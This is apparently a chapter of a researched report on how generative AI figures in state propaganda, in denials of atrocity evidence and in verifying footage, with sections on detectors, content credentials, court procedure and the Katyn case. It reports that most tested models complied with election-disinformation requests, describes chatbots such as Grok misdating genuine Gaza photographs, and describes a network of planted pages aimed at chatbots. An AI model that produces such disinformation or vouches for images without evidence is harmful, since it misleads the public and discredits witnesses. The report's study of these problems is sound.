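DCWeekly.org looked like a Washington news outlet, but its journalists did not exist. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation, a coordinated and usually concealed effort by a state or its agents to shape opinion. The site helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of these stories, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Most of the site's other articles were filler that made it look like a working newspaper.

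At first the operators copied the filler, largely from The Gateway Pundit, an American right-wing site, and the Russian broadcaster RT, sometimes replacing the source's name with their own site's. From 20 September 2023 they had OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite stories, taken mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. Outsiders can date the change because the operators sometimes left the model's notes in the published text. One note contained the phrase "cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians". Others included a score for a story's importance, so the operators probably used the model to choose stories as well as rewrite them.

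*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in the baseline period. This is a conservative estimate, because the baseline excluded the two months just before the switch, when output had slumped.

Individual articles also mixed more topics. Wack and colleagues used software that sorts text into 28 topics, and calculated how widely each article spread across them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, on a measure that is zero when an article keeps to a single topic. The change in sources is better evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics, because the operators could now translate Russian reports and put their own slant on mainstream American ones. Stories about guns and crime also became more common, even after the researchers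 allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

The extra output did not make the articles noticeably less convincing. The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, chosen from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims, by amounts too similar to tell apart, and participants found the site about equally credible whichever set they read from.

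The operators had stolen the earlier articles in that comparison from partisan writers, so GPT-3 was roughly matching those writers rather than the operators themselves. It can't have saved the operators much writing, since copying already took almost no effort. But it gave them text that a search engine could not trace to its source, and it let them use stories that did not already suit their politics.

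The study also can't establish how much of the increase AI caused. Wack and colleagues could not see the operation's costs, and they acknowledge that the operation may have changed in other ways at the same time. They analysed what the site published and did not measure how many people read it.

### What an item costs

During the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm that had tweeted about MH17, had 400 people producing content. At its peak the team published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025). DCWeekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months in the study. The figures are only roughly comparable, because running a fake American persona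 that argues with strangers takes more work than rewriting a news story, and the size of DCWeekly's staff is unknown.

Williams and colleagues also found that a Chinese writing service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten articles a day would cost around $4,500 a month. Google's Gemini model could write the same number for 30 cents, or a tenth of a cent each. Someone who wanted to avoid Google's oversight could run Meta's Llama 3 on a rented computer for about $9 a month. These prices are for 2024 models, but the saving was already so large that further price cuts hardly matter. Most of the 13 models the researchers tested complied with requests for election disinformation, even though the researchers used no tricks to get round the safeguards.

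Text is only one of a campaign's expenses, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes a user it links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians. The operations relied on AI models running on the operators' own computers, but they still employed at least hundreds of people and used thousands of fake accounts. An official has reason to exaggerate the size of his own unit, although OpenAI did find online activity that matched some of his descriptions.

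Another banned user worked with Rybar, the Russian Telegram channel that WarOnFakes relied on to dispute the Bucha satellite pictures. He had ChatGPT edit plans for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which would have cost up to $600,000 a year. One proposal, apparently for interfering in an election, included a network of local agents and large public events. Language models have cut the cost of drafting an article or a plan like this to almost nothing, but someone still has to pay the agents, and nobody has shown a comparable fall in the cost of a whole operation.

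### More versions of a story

Many people in Taiwan and India expected deepfakes to flood their 2024 elections. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people about what happened for *Generative Propaganda* (not the DCWeekly study of the same title). The interviewees were fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who counter propaganda and, in India, also influencers and political consultants who make it.

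Deception was not the main use of AI. Indian creators often made it obvious that a picture was artificial, to avoid defamation charges and protect their reputations. One consultant made an image of a candidate look like a cartoon because people who understood the message did not care whether the picture was real.

The creators gained most in efficiency, because AI let them turn a written message into a video and work in languages they did not speak. AI also made coordinated posting harder to spot. An Indian influencer said that fact-checkers notice when many accounts post the same words, so operators have ChatGPT vary the wording and pay people to post the results. In Taiwan, fact-checkers used to recognise mainland propaganda by its mistakes in converting simplified Chinese characters to the traditional ones used there, and AI helps propagandists avoid them.

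The Taiwanese interviewees worried most about being crowded out. Shortly before the election, a mistranslated government alert described a satellite passing overhead as a missile, and a burst of machine-varied posts followed. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared the tactic to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by sending it more traffic than it can handle.

The interviewees could describe only the uses they had noticed, so the study would miss a deepfake that fooled all of them. Their evidence also concerns elections, where local creators have reputations and careers to lose. Daepp and colleagues point out that foreign operators and anonymous troll groups face few of these restraints.

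Varied wording may make a claim look more popular. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,200 people, using posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about Covid. One group saw the same text repeated, another saw AI paraphrases of it, and a third saw unrelated posts. The paraphrase group gave slightly higher estimates of how many people accepted the false story than the group shown unrelated posts. Identical posts had no reliable effect on these estimates, but the difference between the paraphrase and identical-post groups was small enough to be chance. Neither kind of post reliably increased belief in the story among participants as a whole.

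Rewording a claim is also different from adding a rival explanation, and none of these studies counted rival explanations. Russia's changing accounts of MH17 suggest that it never lacked such explanations.

AI might make more difference to who sees which story. Daepp and colleagues found Indian campaigns adapting videos to viewers' caste and occupation. A state could do the same with denials, telling one audience that an attack was staged and another that rebels carried it out. People who saw only one denial could not notice the contradiction and hold it against the government. This use is plausible, but the studies don't document it, and research on tailoring political messages to individuals has so far found modest gains in persuasion.

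### Forged exhibits

Much of the worry about AI concerns forged evidence, which states produced long before generative AI existed. After MH17 was shot down, Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures with false dates. The forgery failed because investigators could check the dates, so better-looking pictures with the same false dates would have failed too.

AI is most clearly convincing when it forges ordinary people's writing. Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 participants to judge whether news articles, social media profiles and posts came from a person or a machine. Participants attributed the Llama 3 texts to a human 62 per cent of the time, more often than they did texts written by people. The models generally did worst on false voting information for particular parts of London, which required local detail. An invented witness to an atrocity would need the same kind of detail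 about streets and neighbours. The newest model tested dates from April 2024, so newer models may do better.

In the same experiment, the more often participants mistook a model's texts for human writing, the more often they mistook the accompanying human texts for machine writing. They probably expected about half the texts to be artificial, which alone would produce some of this pattern. Still, a reader with the same expectation outside the laboratory will reject some genuine testimony because fakes have improved.

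The Chinese status reports described forged documents and operators who impersonated American officials. The reports also described a fake obituary and fake gravestone photographs for a living dissident, Jie Lijian. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported that such material spread in August 2023. The aim was apparently to harass him, which did not require the forgery to survive an investigation.

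A forgery meant to change the record of an event has to fit everything else people know about it. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told Daepp and colleagues how she recognised a fake video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party. She did not need to find a flaw in the picture, because she reasoned that if he had really said it, the major American and British news organisations would have been reporting the uproar.

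Some operations fake the source instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama as experts. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The site also published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. ChatGPT wrote only the posts advertising this material, so most of the institute's apparent authority came from plagiarism.

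AI has therefore made it easier to invent a witness or commentator than to fabricate evidence that holds up against independent records. None of this work tested what viewers believe when they see AI-made evidence beside genuine footage of the same atrocity.

### How persuasive AI is

In the best-known early experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021 about the main claims of six covert propaganda articles, probably from Russia or Iran. One article claimed that the United States had invented reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify striking an air base. Across the six topics, 24.4 per cent of people who had not read an article on the topic agreed with the propaganda's claim. That rose to 47.4 per cent among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent among those who read GPT-3's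 version. When the researchers improved the instructions and picked the best of three results, GPT-3 reached 52.7 per cent. Even without that help, GPT-3 nearly matched the propagandists, whose English was often poor, about a year before ChatGPT was released.

By 2026 AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change others' minds in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the political topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, while AI moved it by about 14. In a separate test with real money, AI raised the average donation to Save the Children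 by 21 pence out of a possible pound, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Speed explains much of the AI's advantage over human debaters. The AI replied almost instantly with about 290 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

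This fits Christopher Paul's view that volume is persuasive, although here the effect appeared within single conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. Someone defending the Russian account of Bucha who could raise 37 objections in that time would be hard to answer, even if most were as weak as the one based on the raindrop on the windscreen.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4. The latter was too small to distinguish from zero.

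People in these experiments had agreed to argue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who had not. The researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, it quietly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, raising the subject only where it fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary version of the chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

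The single open conversation shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction, while the eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which could easily be chance. On a scale that combined three questions, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

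Forty per cent of the covert group never encountered the argument, although the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs and money and added features to steer people towards it. Those who did encounter it moved only a little more, by about 0.07 standard deviations. Even this restrained effort led users to find the chatbot more biased and made them less willing to recommend it.

The tenfold gap probably exaggerates the lasting difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward. If that effect faded as much as the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, it would fall to about 0.05 standard deviations, close to the covert result, though the covert effect would presumably fade too.

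These experiments all measured whether people adopted a claim or a policy, but a doubt campaign can succeed without achieving that. No participant had to weigh a well-documented crime against a denial. AI can also argue for the truth. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Whichever side can get people to start a conversation with its AI may have the advantage.

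### Reach

The Rybar case is a rare example of text from the same AI prompt reaching different audiences. An operator generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six X accounts each posted one of them. The most successful had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the text. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

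Operators with few followers can reach readers through news outlets. A user who was probably in Russia wrote articles that praised Moscow and criticised the West, and African news sites published many articles of this kind under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research archive. The operation's success depended on editors not checking who he was. Its Facebook pages did much worse, and the largest that OpenAI counted had about 3,000 followers.

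AI-written posts mostly get little attention unless they come from accounts with followers or careless editors publish them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes operators who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company serving provincial governments. They posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, and most of their posts drew little or no response. The Burke Institute's posts also typically had few views, although Telegram channels linked to the campaign had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

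Propagandists are also trying to reach people through other companies' chatbots by planting web pages for the chatbots to find. The main example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that repeat Kremlin claims. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has tested chatbots by putting false claims to them. In seven audits after Anthropic's chatbot Claude gained web search in March 2025, it found only two cases of Claude citing the network to support a falsehood. That result covers one chatbot, and others may be less selective about their sources.

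One of the claims NewsGuard used in April 2026 was that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians dying each month while crossing the river Tisza to avoid the draft. Matryoshka, a Russian operation that impersonates credible organisations, had invented the claim, and eleven Pravda sites repeated it. A chatbot that treated those pages as independent confirmation would be counting one source eleven times. Planted pages should work best on obscure claims that no reliable outlet has covered, and much less well on MH17, where a search also turns up court judgments. The audience for political answers is also small. Weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite.

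So in the operations that have come to light, AI has supplied text but not an audience. Most of the evidence comes from the companies whose products the operators used, and those companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company found, not as typical misuse. OpenAI also has an interest in one of the Chinese campaigns it exposed in June, because fake accounts linked to that campaign had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

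The companies also can't see operators who run models on their own computers. In October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help, which OpenAI learned only because the user returned at the end of the month and asked ChatGPT to polish the progress report.

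## Tests of ways to show that a recording is genuine

When a government dismisses a genuine recording as AI-made, experts or software can examine the file for traces of AI, the witness can produce a record of where the file came from, or investigators can match what the recording shows to independent evidence. Researchers have tested the first method most thoroughly, with poor results.

### Examining the picture

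In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in everyday legal disputes, showing things like dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had a language model describe each one and gave the descriptions to six image generators, which produced 1,200 synthetic counterparts. Then 136 adults without forensic training each judged ten real and ten synthetic pictures.

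Excluding "unsure" answers, participants were right 64.8 per cent of the time. They called 35.8 per cent of the real photographs fake, which is the mistake a lying official wants people to make. On pictures from the two strongest generators they did no better than chance. They did worst on real receipts, rejecting 51.3 per cent of them, often because of creases and crooked text that are normal on thermal paper. Participants knew that some of the pictures were synthetic, so they were probably more suspicious than people usually are, though people who have just heard a minister call a video AI-made are also on their guard.

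Four general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, made the opposite mistake and classified many synthetic images as real. None of them labelled any of the 200 real photographs fake, but on average they detected only 44 per cent of the synthetic images, and only 5.9 per cent of those from the generator Gemini 3 Pro Image. They answered "real" unless there was strong evidence against it. GPT-5.1 justified 96 per cent of its "real" verdicts with stock phrases, such as that there were no visible signs of AI.

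A verdict of "real" from such a model is therefore weak support for a witness. The models called every real photograph real, but also 56 per cent of the fakes, so the verdict is only 1.8 times as likely for a real photograph as for a fake. If the forger used Gemini 3 Pro Image, that likelihood ratio falls to 1.06, which makes the verdict almost worthless. Asking several models adds little, because they tend to miss the same pictures. All four missed the same 38.8 per cent of the fakes, about four times as many as if their errors were independent. Three detectors built for the task did even worse, and the best caught 9.2 per cent of the fakes.

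### When most of the footage is genuine

Other detectors catch more fakes but also wrongly flag real pictures. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran three freely available detectors on 2,000 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 real photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The first wrongly flagged one real photograph but caught only 7.5 per cent of the fakes. The second flagged 5.5 per cent of the real photographs and caught 79.1 per cent of the fakes. The third flagged 16.8 per cent of the real photographs and caught 85 per cent of the fakes.

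Suppose investigators hold 1,000 recordings from a war, 950 genuine and 50 fake, and the detectors make errors at the same rates as in Ali's test. The results would be roughly as follows:

| Rule for calling a recording fake | Genuine recordings flagged (of 950) | Fakes flagged (of 50) | Share of flagged recordings that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious detector | fewer than 1 | 4 | 11% |
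| Middle detector | 52 | 40 | 57% |
| Most aggressive detector | 160 | 43 | 79% |
| Any one of the three | 197 | 48 | 80% |
| At least two of the three | 16 | 35 | 31% |

When there are nineteen genuine recordings for every fake, more than half of the recordings that the middle detector flags are genuine. In Ali's test, where half of the pictures were real, only 6.5 per cent of its flags were wrong. The same detector makes more false accusations here because even a small error rate adds up when most recordings are genuine.

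An official who wants to discredit footage can run all three detectors and cite any that labels it fake, which would work on about one genuine recording in five. Requiring two detectors to agree that a recording is fake cuts the number of genuine recordings flagged to 16 but lets 15 of the 50 fakes through. That rule suits a court that wants to protect authentic evidence, but not an editor who is mainly afraid of publishing a forgery.

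The actual rates could be better or worse. A commercial detector from the company Hive flagged none of 200 real photographs and caught 84 per cent of the fakes. With a sample that small, its false-alarm rate could still be 1.8 per cent, which would mean 17 false accusations among the 950.

War footage is also harder to judge than Flickr pictures, because people forward it through apps that shrink and compress it. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that resizing and re-saving an image once, or blurring it slightly, lowered trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on pictures that had circulated with claims about public events, 638 of them genuine photographs. All ten set-ups did worse on these pictures than they did on average across eight earlier benchmarks.

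Even a perfect detector would leave many disputes open. *WildAIGC-Bench* points out that a genuine photograph with the wrong date can support a false story without any AI. The people who said that footage from the school in Minab showed a 2014 attack in Pakistan were not claiming that it was AI-generated, so a detector could not have refuted them.

### Chatbots as referees

Few people have a forensic detector, so many ask a chatbot. For CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism showed seven chatbots ten genuine photographs by agency photojournalists and asked whether each was real, who took it, where and when. Only 14 of 280 answers gave the right place, date and photographer. Every chatbot called at least one of the photographs AI-generated. OpenAI's o4-mini-high mislabeled six this way, and GPT-5 mislabeled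 a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza.

The models that Tan and colleagues tested never made this mistake. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the conflict. Tan and colleagues asked the models to judge the picture alone, whereas the Tow Center's chatbots could search the web and often justified calling a photograph AI-generated by wrongly stating that no news outlet had published it. Most of them searched by describing the picture in words, which is a bad way to find a particular image, so a failed search was little evidence that the picture was fake. One chatbot mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for a kitchen shelled in Ukraine, because the same description fitted both.

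In the best documented wartime errors, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, correctly classified photographs as real but gave the wrong country. In the summer of 2025 it misidentified an AFP photograph of a starving girl in Gaza as one taken in Yemen nearly seven years earlier. Critics then accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation, according to Al-Monitor (2025). Grok also misidentified a photograph of another girl, who was begging for food in Gaza, as one taken in Iraq in 2014, and DW found many users repeating this to dismiss the picture.

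AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake* describes an error by Grok that directly helped Israel's government. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had said there was "no starvation in Gaza", and the American senator Bernie Sanders replied with two photographs of an emaciated child. Grok's reply to a user wrongly dated them to 2016, which cast doubt on the photographs without the government having to challenge them itself.

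Grok and Google's Gemini also misidentified the aerial photograph of the Minab graves, Gemini as burials after the 2023 earthquake in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, and Grok as Covid burials in Jakarta in 2021. Shashank Shekhar Jha, an Indian lawyer, similarly claimed that the photograph came from Indonesia during the pandemic, but he may not have got the idea from Grok.

The chatbots' answers are also inconsistent. In June 2025 hundreds of users asked Grok about an AI-made video of a bombed airport, and its answers changed from "likely shows real damage" to "likely not authentic", sometimes within minutes, according to Michigan Public (2025). DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), an analysis of about 130,000 posts, found Grok's verdicts inaccurate and conflicting, so people on either side can quote the one they prefer. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also accepted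 as genuine a protest picture that someone had made with Gemini, according to RNZ (2025).

Fact-checkers write about chatbots when the chatbots fail, so these cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. The Tow Center's test gives an error rate, but it covers only ten pictures and models from 2025. Newer models also make mistakes. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave wrong answers about fake images and false claims, even after its fact-checkers had published corrections.

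### Signing at capture

A camera or phone can record a picture's origin when it is taken, so that nobody has to guess it from the finished picture. Software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs it with a secret key stored on the device. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file hasn't been altered. Content credentials extend this to a signed history of the file, which can include the device, later edits and any use of AI. They follow a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body.

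*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* explains that a valid credential shows nobody has changed the signed statements, but not that the signer is honest or that the event happened as the file suggests. A camera will also sign a picture of a staged scene. A signature would therefore have only partly answered Russia's claims about Bucha, which were mostly that Ukraine had staged the scene.

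Several apps adapt these methods for people who record abuses. ProofMode attaches signed data about when and where someone took a picture. Tella encrypts recordings and hides them on the phone. Alimardani and Rigot explain that both let witnesses control the identifying data attached to their evidence. eyeWitness to Atrocities, which the International Bar Association launched in 2015, records the time, the location and a hash, and sends the footage to a secure archive so that lawyers can later show who has held it. Nobody seems to have measured how often any of these apps changes the mind of a sceptical viewer or judge.

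The record of a file's origin often disappears before the file reaches the public. X strips content credentials when a user uploads a file, and Ali found none on the AI images he checked from the site. A hidden watermark, a signal that a generator embeds in the pixels, survives uploading better, but only some generators add one. In Ali's sample, from the week after GPT-Image-2 launched, OpenAI's tool found the company's watermark in only 36 of 200 images, apparently because OpenAI had started adding it partway through the week. The tool found no watermark in 200 real photographs. Tan and colleagues write that a forger can remove a watermark by having another model lightly repaint the image.

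The data that authenticate a recording, such as its time, place and device signature, can also identify the person who made it, for example when a guard searches phones at a checkpoint. A witness can leave out some of these data, but the file is then weaker evidence.

Using AI to blur faces for people's protection can also make an authentic photograph look AI-generated. On 28 November 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph of himself watching football with his father, and a checking tool found OpenAI's watermark in it. He said he had used AI to blur some family pictures in the background. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that he then posted the original with those pictures blocked out, and that the tool found no watermark in that version. The watermark correctly indicated that AI had processed the photograph,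 but it did not mean that AI had invented the scene. A witness who blurs protesters' faces with the same software is open to the accusation that the scene is invented, and may not be able to publish the original without endangering the protesters.

Most witnesses will have no credential, and their files may look more suspicious as signing spreads, as the probability model predicts. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* therefore recommends that judges normally treat a missing credential as neutral, especially for footage that is older, reposted or from a war zone.

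### Matching a recording to independent sources

A forger controls everything in the file, so investigators who examine only the file have fewer signs of forgery to find as generators improve. When they compare the file with satellite images, weather records and other people's recordings, the forger also has to match facts that he does not control and may not know, and a better image generator doesn't help him do that.

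If fake videos became indistinguishable from real ones, examining the file would be useless, but comparing the video with satellite images could still help show whether it is genuine. For illustration, if a genuine video would match the satellite record nine times in ten, and a fake made without access to that record would match one time in twenty, a match is 18 times as likely for a genuine video as for a fake (a likelihood ratio of 18). This holds however good the forger's software is, as long as he has not seen the satellite record. If he can study the images before he makes the video, a match is much weaker evidence. Evidence that surfaces only after the recording is public is therefore especially valuable, as the satellite images of Bucha were.

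Grok repeatedly labelled a photograph of a fire in Glasgow as AI-generated. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* reports that fact-checkers found the street near Glasgow Central Station and matched details of the scene to other pictures of the same fire. Anyone could repeat that comparison, but nobody could inspect how Grok had reached its verdict.

Chatbots can help with geolocation if someone checks their suggestions. CJR cites a Bellingcat test in which several ChatGPT models beat Google's image search at this task. Foeke Postma, who ran the test, uses them to point out details he might otherwise miss, such as vegetation or building styles. An investigator can check a suggested street on a map, but a verdict of "real" or "fake" usually comes without any evidence to check.

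Corroboration fails when the sources only look independent. The fake pictures from the Iranian agency SalamPix also fooled DW, as its journalists Baig and Kietzmann (2026) acknowledge in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*. An editor who saw the same picture at several respected organisations still had only one source for it.

Some recordings contain nothing to match. The photographs of blood on a Shiraz pavement show only the ground, and the recording of the walkie-talkie conversation about bombing civilians has only sound. In such cases, the best support may be testimony from the person who made the recording, if they can speak safely.

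### The deepfake objection in court

American courts have rejected some attempts to dismiss recordings as possible deepfakes. In 2022 a jury convicted Guy Reffitt over the attack on the US Capitol after his lawyer suggested that video evidence against him might be a deepfake. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded remarks by its chief executive, Elon Musk, might be fake because he was a frequent target of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker rejected this argument in a tentative ruling, reasoning that it would let famous people disown anything they had said in public. These cases don't establish that the defence always fails, or show how a court would treat an objection backed by an expert or a detector.

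Courts also can't treat every objection to a recording as a trick, because some recordings are forged. Tan and colleagues describe a California court that rejected a video supposedly showing a real witness because it was AI-generated, and sanctioned the party that had submitted it.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* proposes a three-step procedure for the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. In the paper, "synthetic doubt" means an objection that a piece of digital evidence may be AI-made or AI-altered.

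1. The party offering a recording explains where it came from, how investigators collected and preserved it, and what AI editing they know of. The explanation should be fuller if the recording is central to the case.
2. The party objecting gives a specific reason for doubt, such as a missing original, versions that conflict, or a watermark from an image generator. Saying that videos can be faked is not enough.
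3. If the reason is specific enough, the judges choose a proportionate response. They can order the original file, hear experts, look for corroboration or give the recording less weight. They should exclude it only in exceptional cases.

The second step would require a defendant to identify a reason for doubt, but not to prove that the recording is fake. This is meant to address the objection that the step makes him prove his innocence, which the ICC's founding treaty forbids. The proposal compares the step to the ICC's rule that a defendant must give notice of an alibi, which leaves the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If his reason were too vague, he would lose only the closer review and could still argue that the recording deserves little weight. Prosecutors who call defence evidence fake would also have to give specific reasons.

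The requirement could still be unfair to a defendant whose opponents hold the original file, since he may need it to find a specific flaw. Under the proposal, judges would therefore consider ordering disclosure before dismissing his objection as vague.

No ICC chamber has ruled on a fully argued objection of this kind, so the proposal tests its procedure on past cases. In 2017 the court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, that relied on social media videos of executions. Under this procedure, he could not have weakened the videos as evidence merely by pointing out that deepfakes exist, and the lack of content credentials on footage from 2017 would not have counted against them.

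Detectors could weaken the second step. A bare screenshot of a detector's score would not be enough, but a documented alert about a particular face or stretch of audio might be, and the objector would not yet have to show how reliable the tool was. In Ali's test, a fifth of the real photographs set off at least one of three detectors, so a lawyer who tried several tools would often find an alert to document. Judges could make this tactic harder by requiring the objector to disclose every tool he tried and every result.

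## Which institutional responses have worked

A court that accepts a recording as genuine gives the public a reliable record, but the government that disputed the recording may go on disputing it, and nobody may go to prison. A response to manufactured doubt can therefore succeed in one way and fail in another. Four outcomes are worth keeping apart:

1. an authoritative record, meaning findings by a body that publishes its evidence and reasoning
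2. belief among undecided audiences, meaning that people with no stake in the dispute accept the findings
3. legal or political consequences for those responsible
4. an end to the denial by the accused government

Older cases help most with the third and fourth outcomes, because archives have opened and the consequences have had decades to appear.

### Katyn

After the Red Army invaded eastern Poland in September 1939, the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, held Polish officers, reservists and officials in three camps. In the spring of 1940 it shot them on Stalin's orders. A 1959 KGB memorandum recorded 21,857 dead, according to Fischer's *Stalin's Killing Field*, a history published by the CIA.

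In April 1943, German forces announced that they had found mass graves in the Katyn forest and blamed the Soviet Union for the killings. The accusation was true, but it came from Nazi Germany, whose propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, hoped to use it to split the Allies. Stalin broke off relations with the Polish government in exile when it asked for an international inquiry.

The Soviet Union responded with its own investigation. The NKVD destroyed a cemetery built by the Polish Red Cross and removed other evidence. A commission under the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko then blamed the Germans and dated the killings to 1941. The commission interviewed more than a hundred witnesses and exhumed bodies, which gave its report "a veneer of credibility", according to Stanford's Hoover Institution. In January 1944, three American journalists and the US ambassador's daughter, Kathleen Harriman, viewed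 the planted exhibits and endorsed the findings. Harriman later withdrew her endorsement before Congress.

The United States helped hide the truth about Katyn. Colonel John Van Vliet, whom the Germans had taken there as a prisoner of war, reported in 1945 that the Soviets were guilty, but the army's intelligence chief suppressed his report. President Roosevelt ordered his envoy George Earle not to publish the same conclusion. Documents that the US National Archives released in 2012 show that two American prisoners had also sent coded messages about Katyn, according to The Moscow Times' *Secret memos show US hushed up Katyn crime*.

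A congressional committee heard 81 witnesses on the Katyn massacre in 1951 and 1952. It was the fullest inquiry up to that point, but its chairman could not get the UN to bring the case before the International Court of Justice. Strong physical evidence also lay unused in American archives. German reconnaissance planes had photographed the forest before, during and after the German occupation. In 1981 a CIA analyst, Robert Poirier, used these photographs to show that the ground over the graves had changed before the Germans arrived and not while they were there. Newspapers later applied similar reasoning to satellite pictures of Bucha. But Poirier's article appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the photographs reached the public only in 1991.

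By then the denial had ended for other reasons. Polish historians were pressing their Soviet counterparts for records, demonstrators in Warsaw were demanding an inquiry, and Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers warned him in 1989 that "time is not our ally". On 13 April 1990 the news agency Tass admitted Soviet responsibility. According to the Hoover Institution, the statement put the number of dead at about 15,000 and blamed Stalin's police chief, Lavrenty Beria, which spared Stalin and the Communist Party. The Irish Times' *Sordid, secret tale of papers proving Katyn killings were approved by Stalin* reports that Gorbachev handed over the archive containing the execution order only two days before he resigned in December 1991. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, gave Poland a copy in 1992. In 1959 the head of the KGB had proposed burning the files, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused for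 unknown reasons.

Russia's parliament later acknowledged that Stalin had ordered the Katyn massacre, but nobody went to prison for it, and the denial never fully ended. In 1996 the parliament's bookshop sold a book that again blamed the Germans. Fischer also describes a Russian demand in 1998 that Poland investigate the deaths of Soviet prisoners in Polish camps after the war of 1919 to 1921. Many prisoners did die there, but the demand diverted attention from Katyn.

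### Korean Air Lines flight 007

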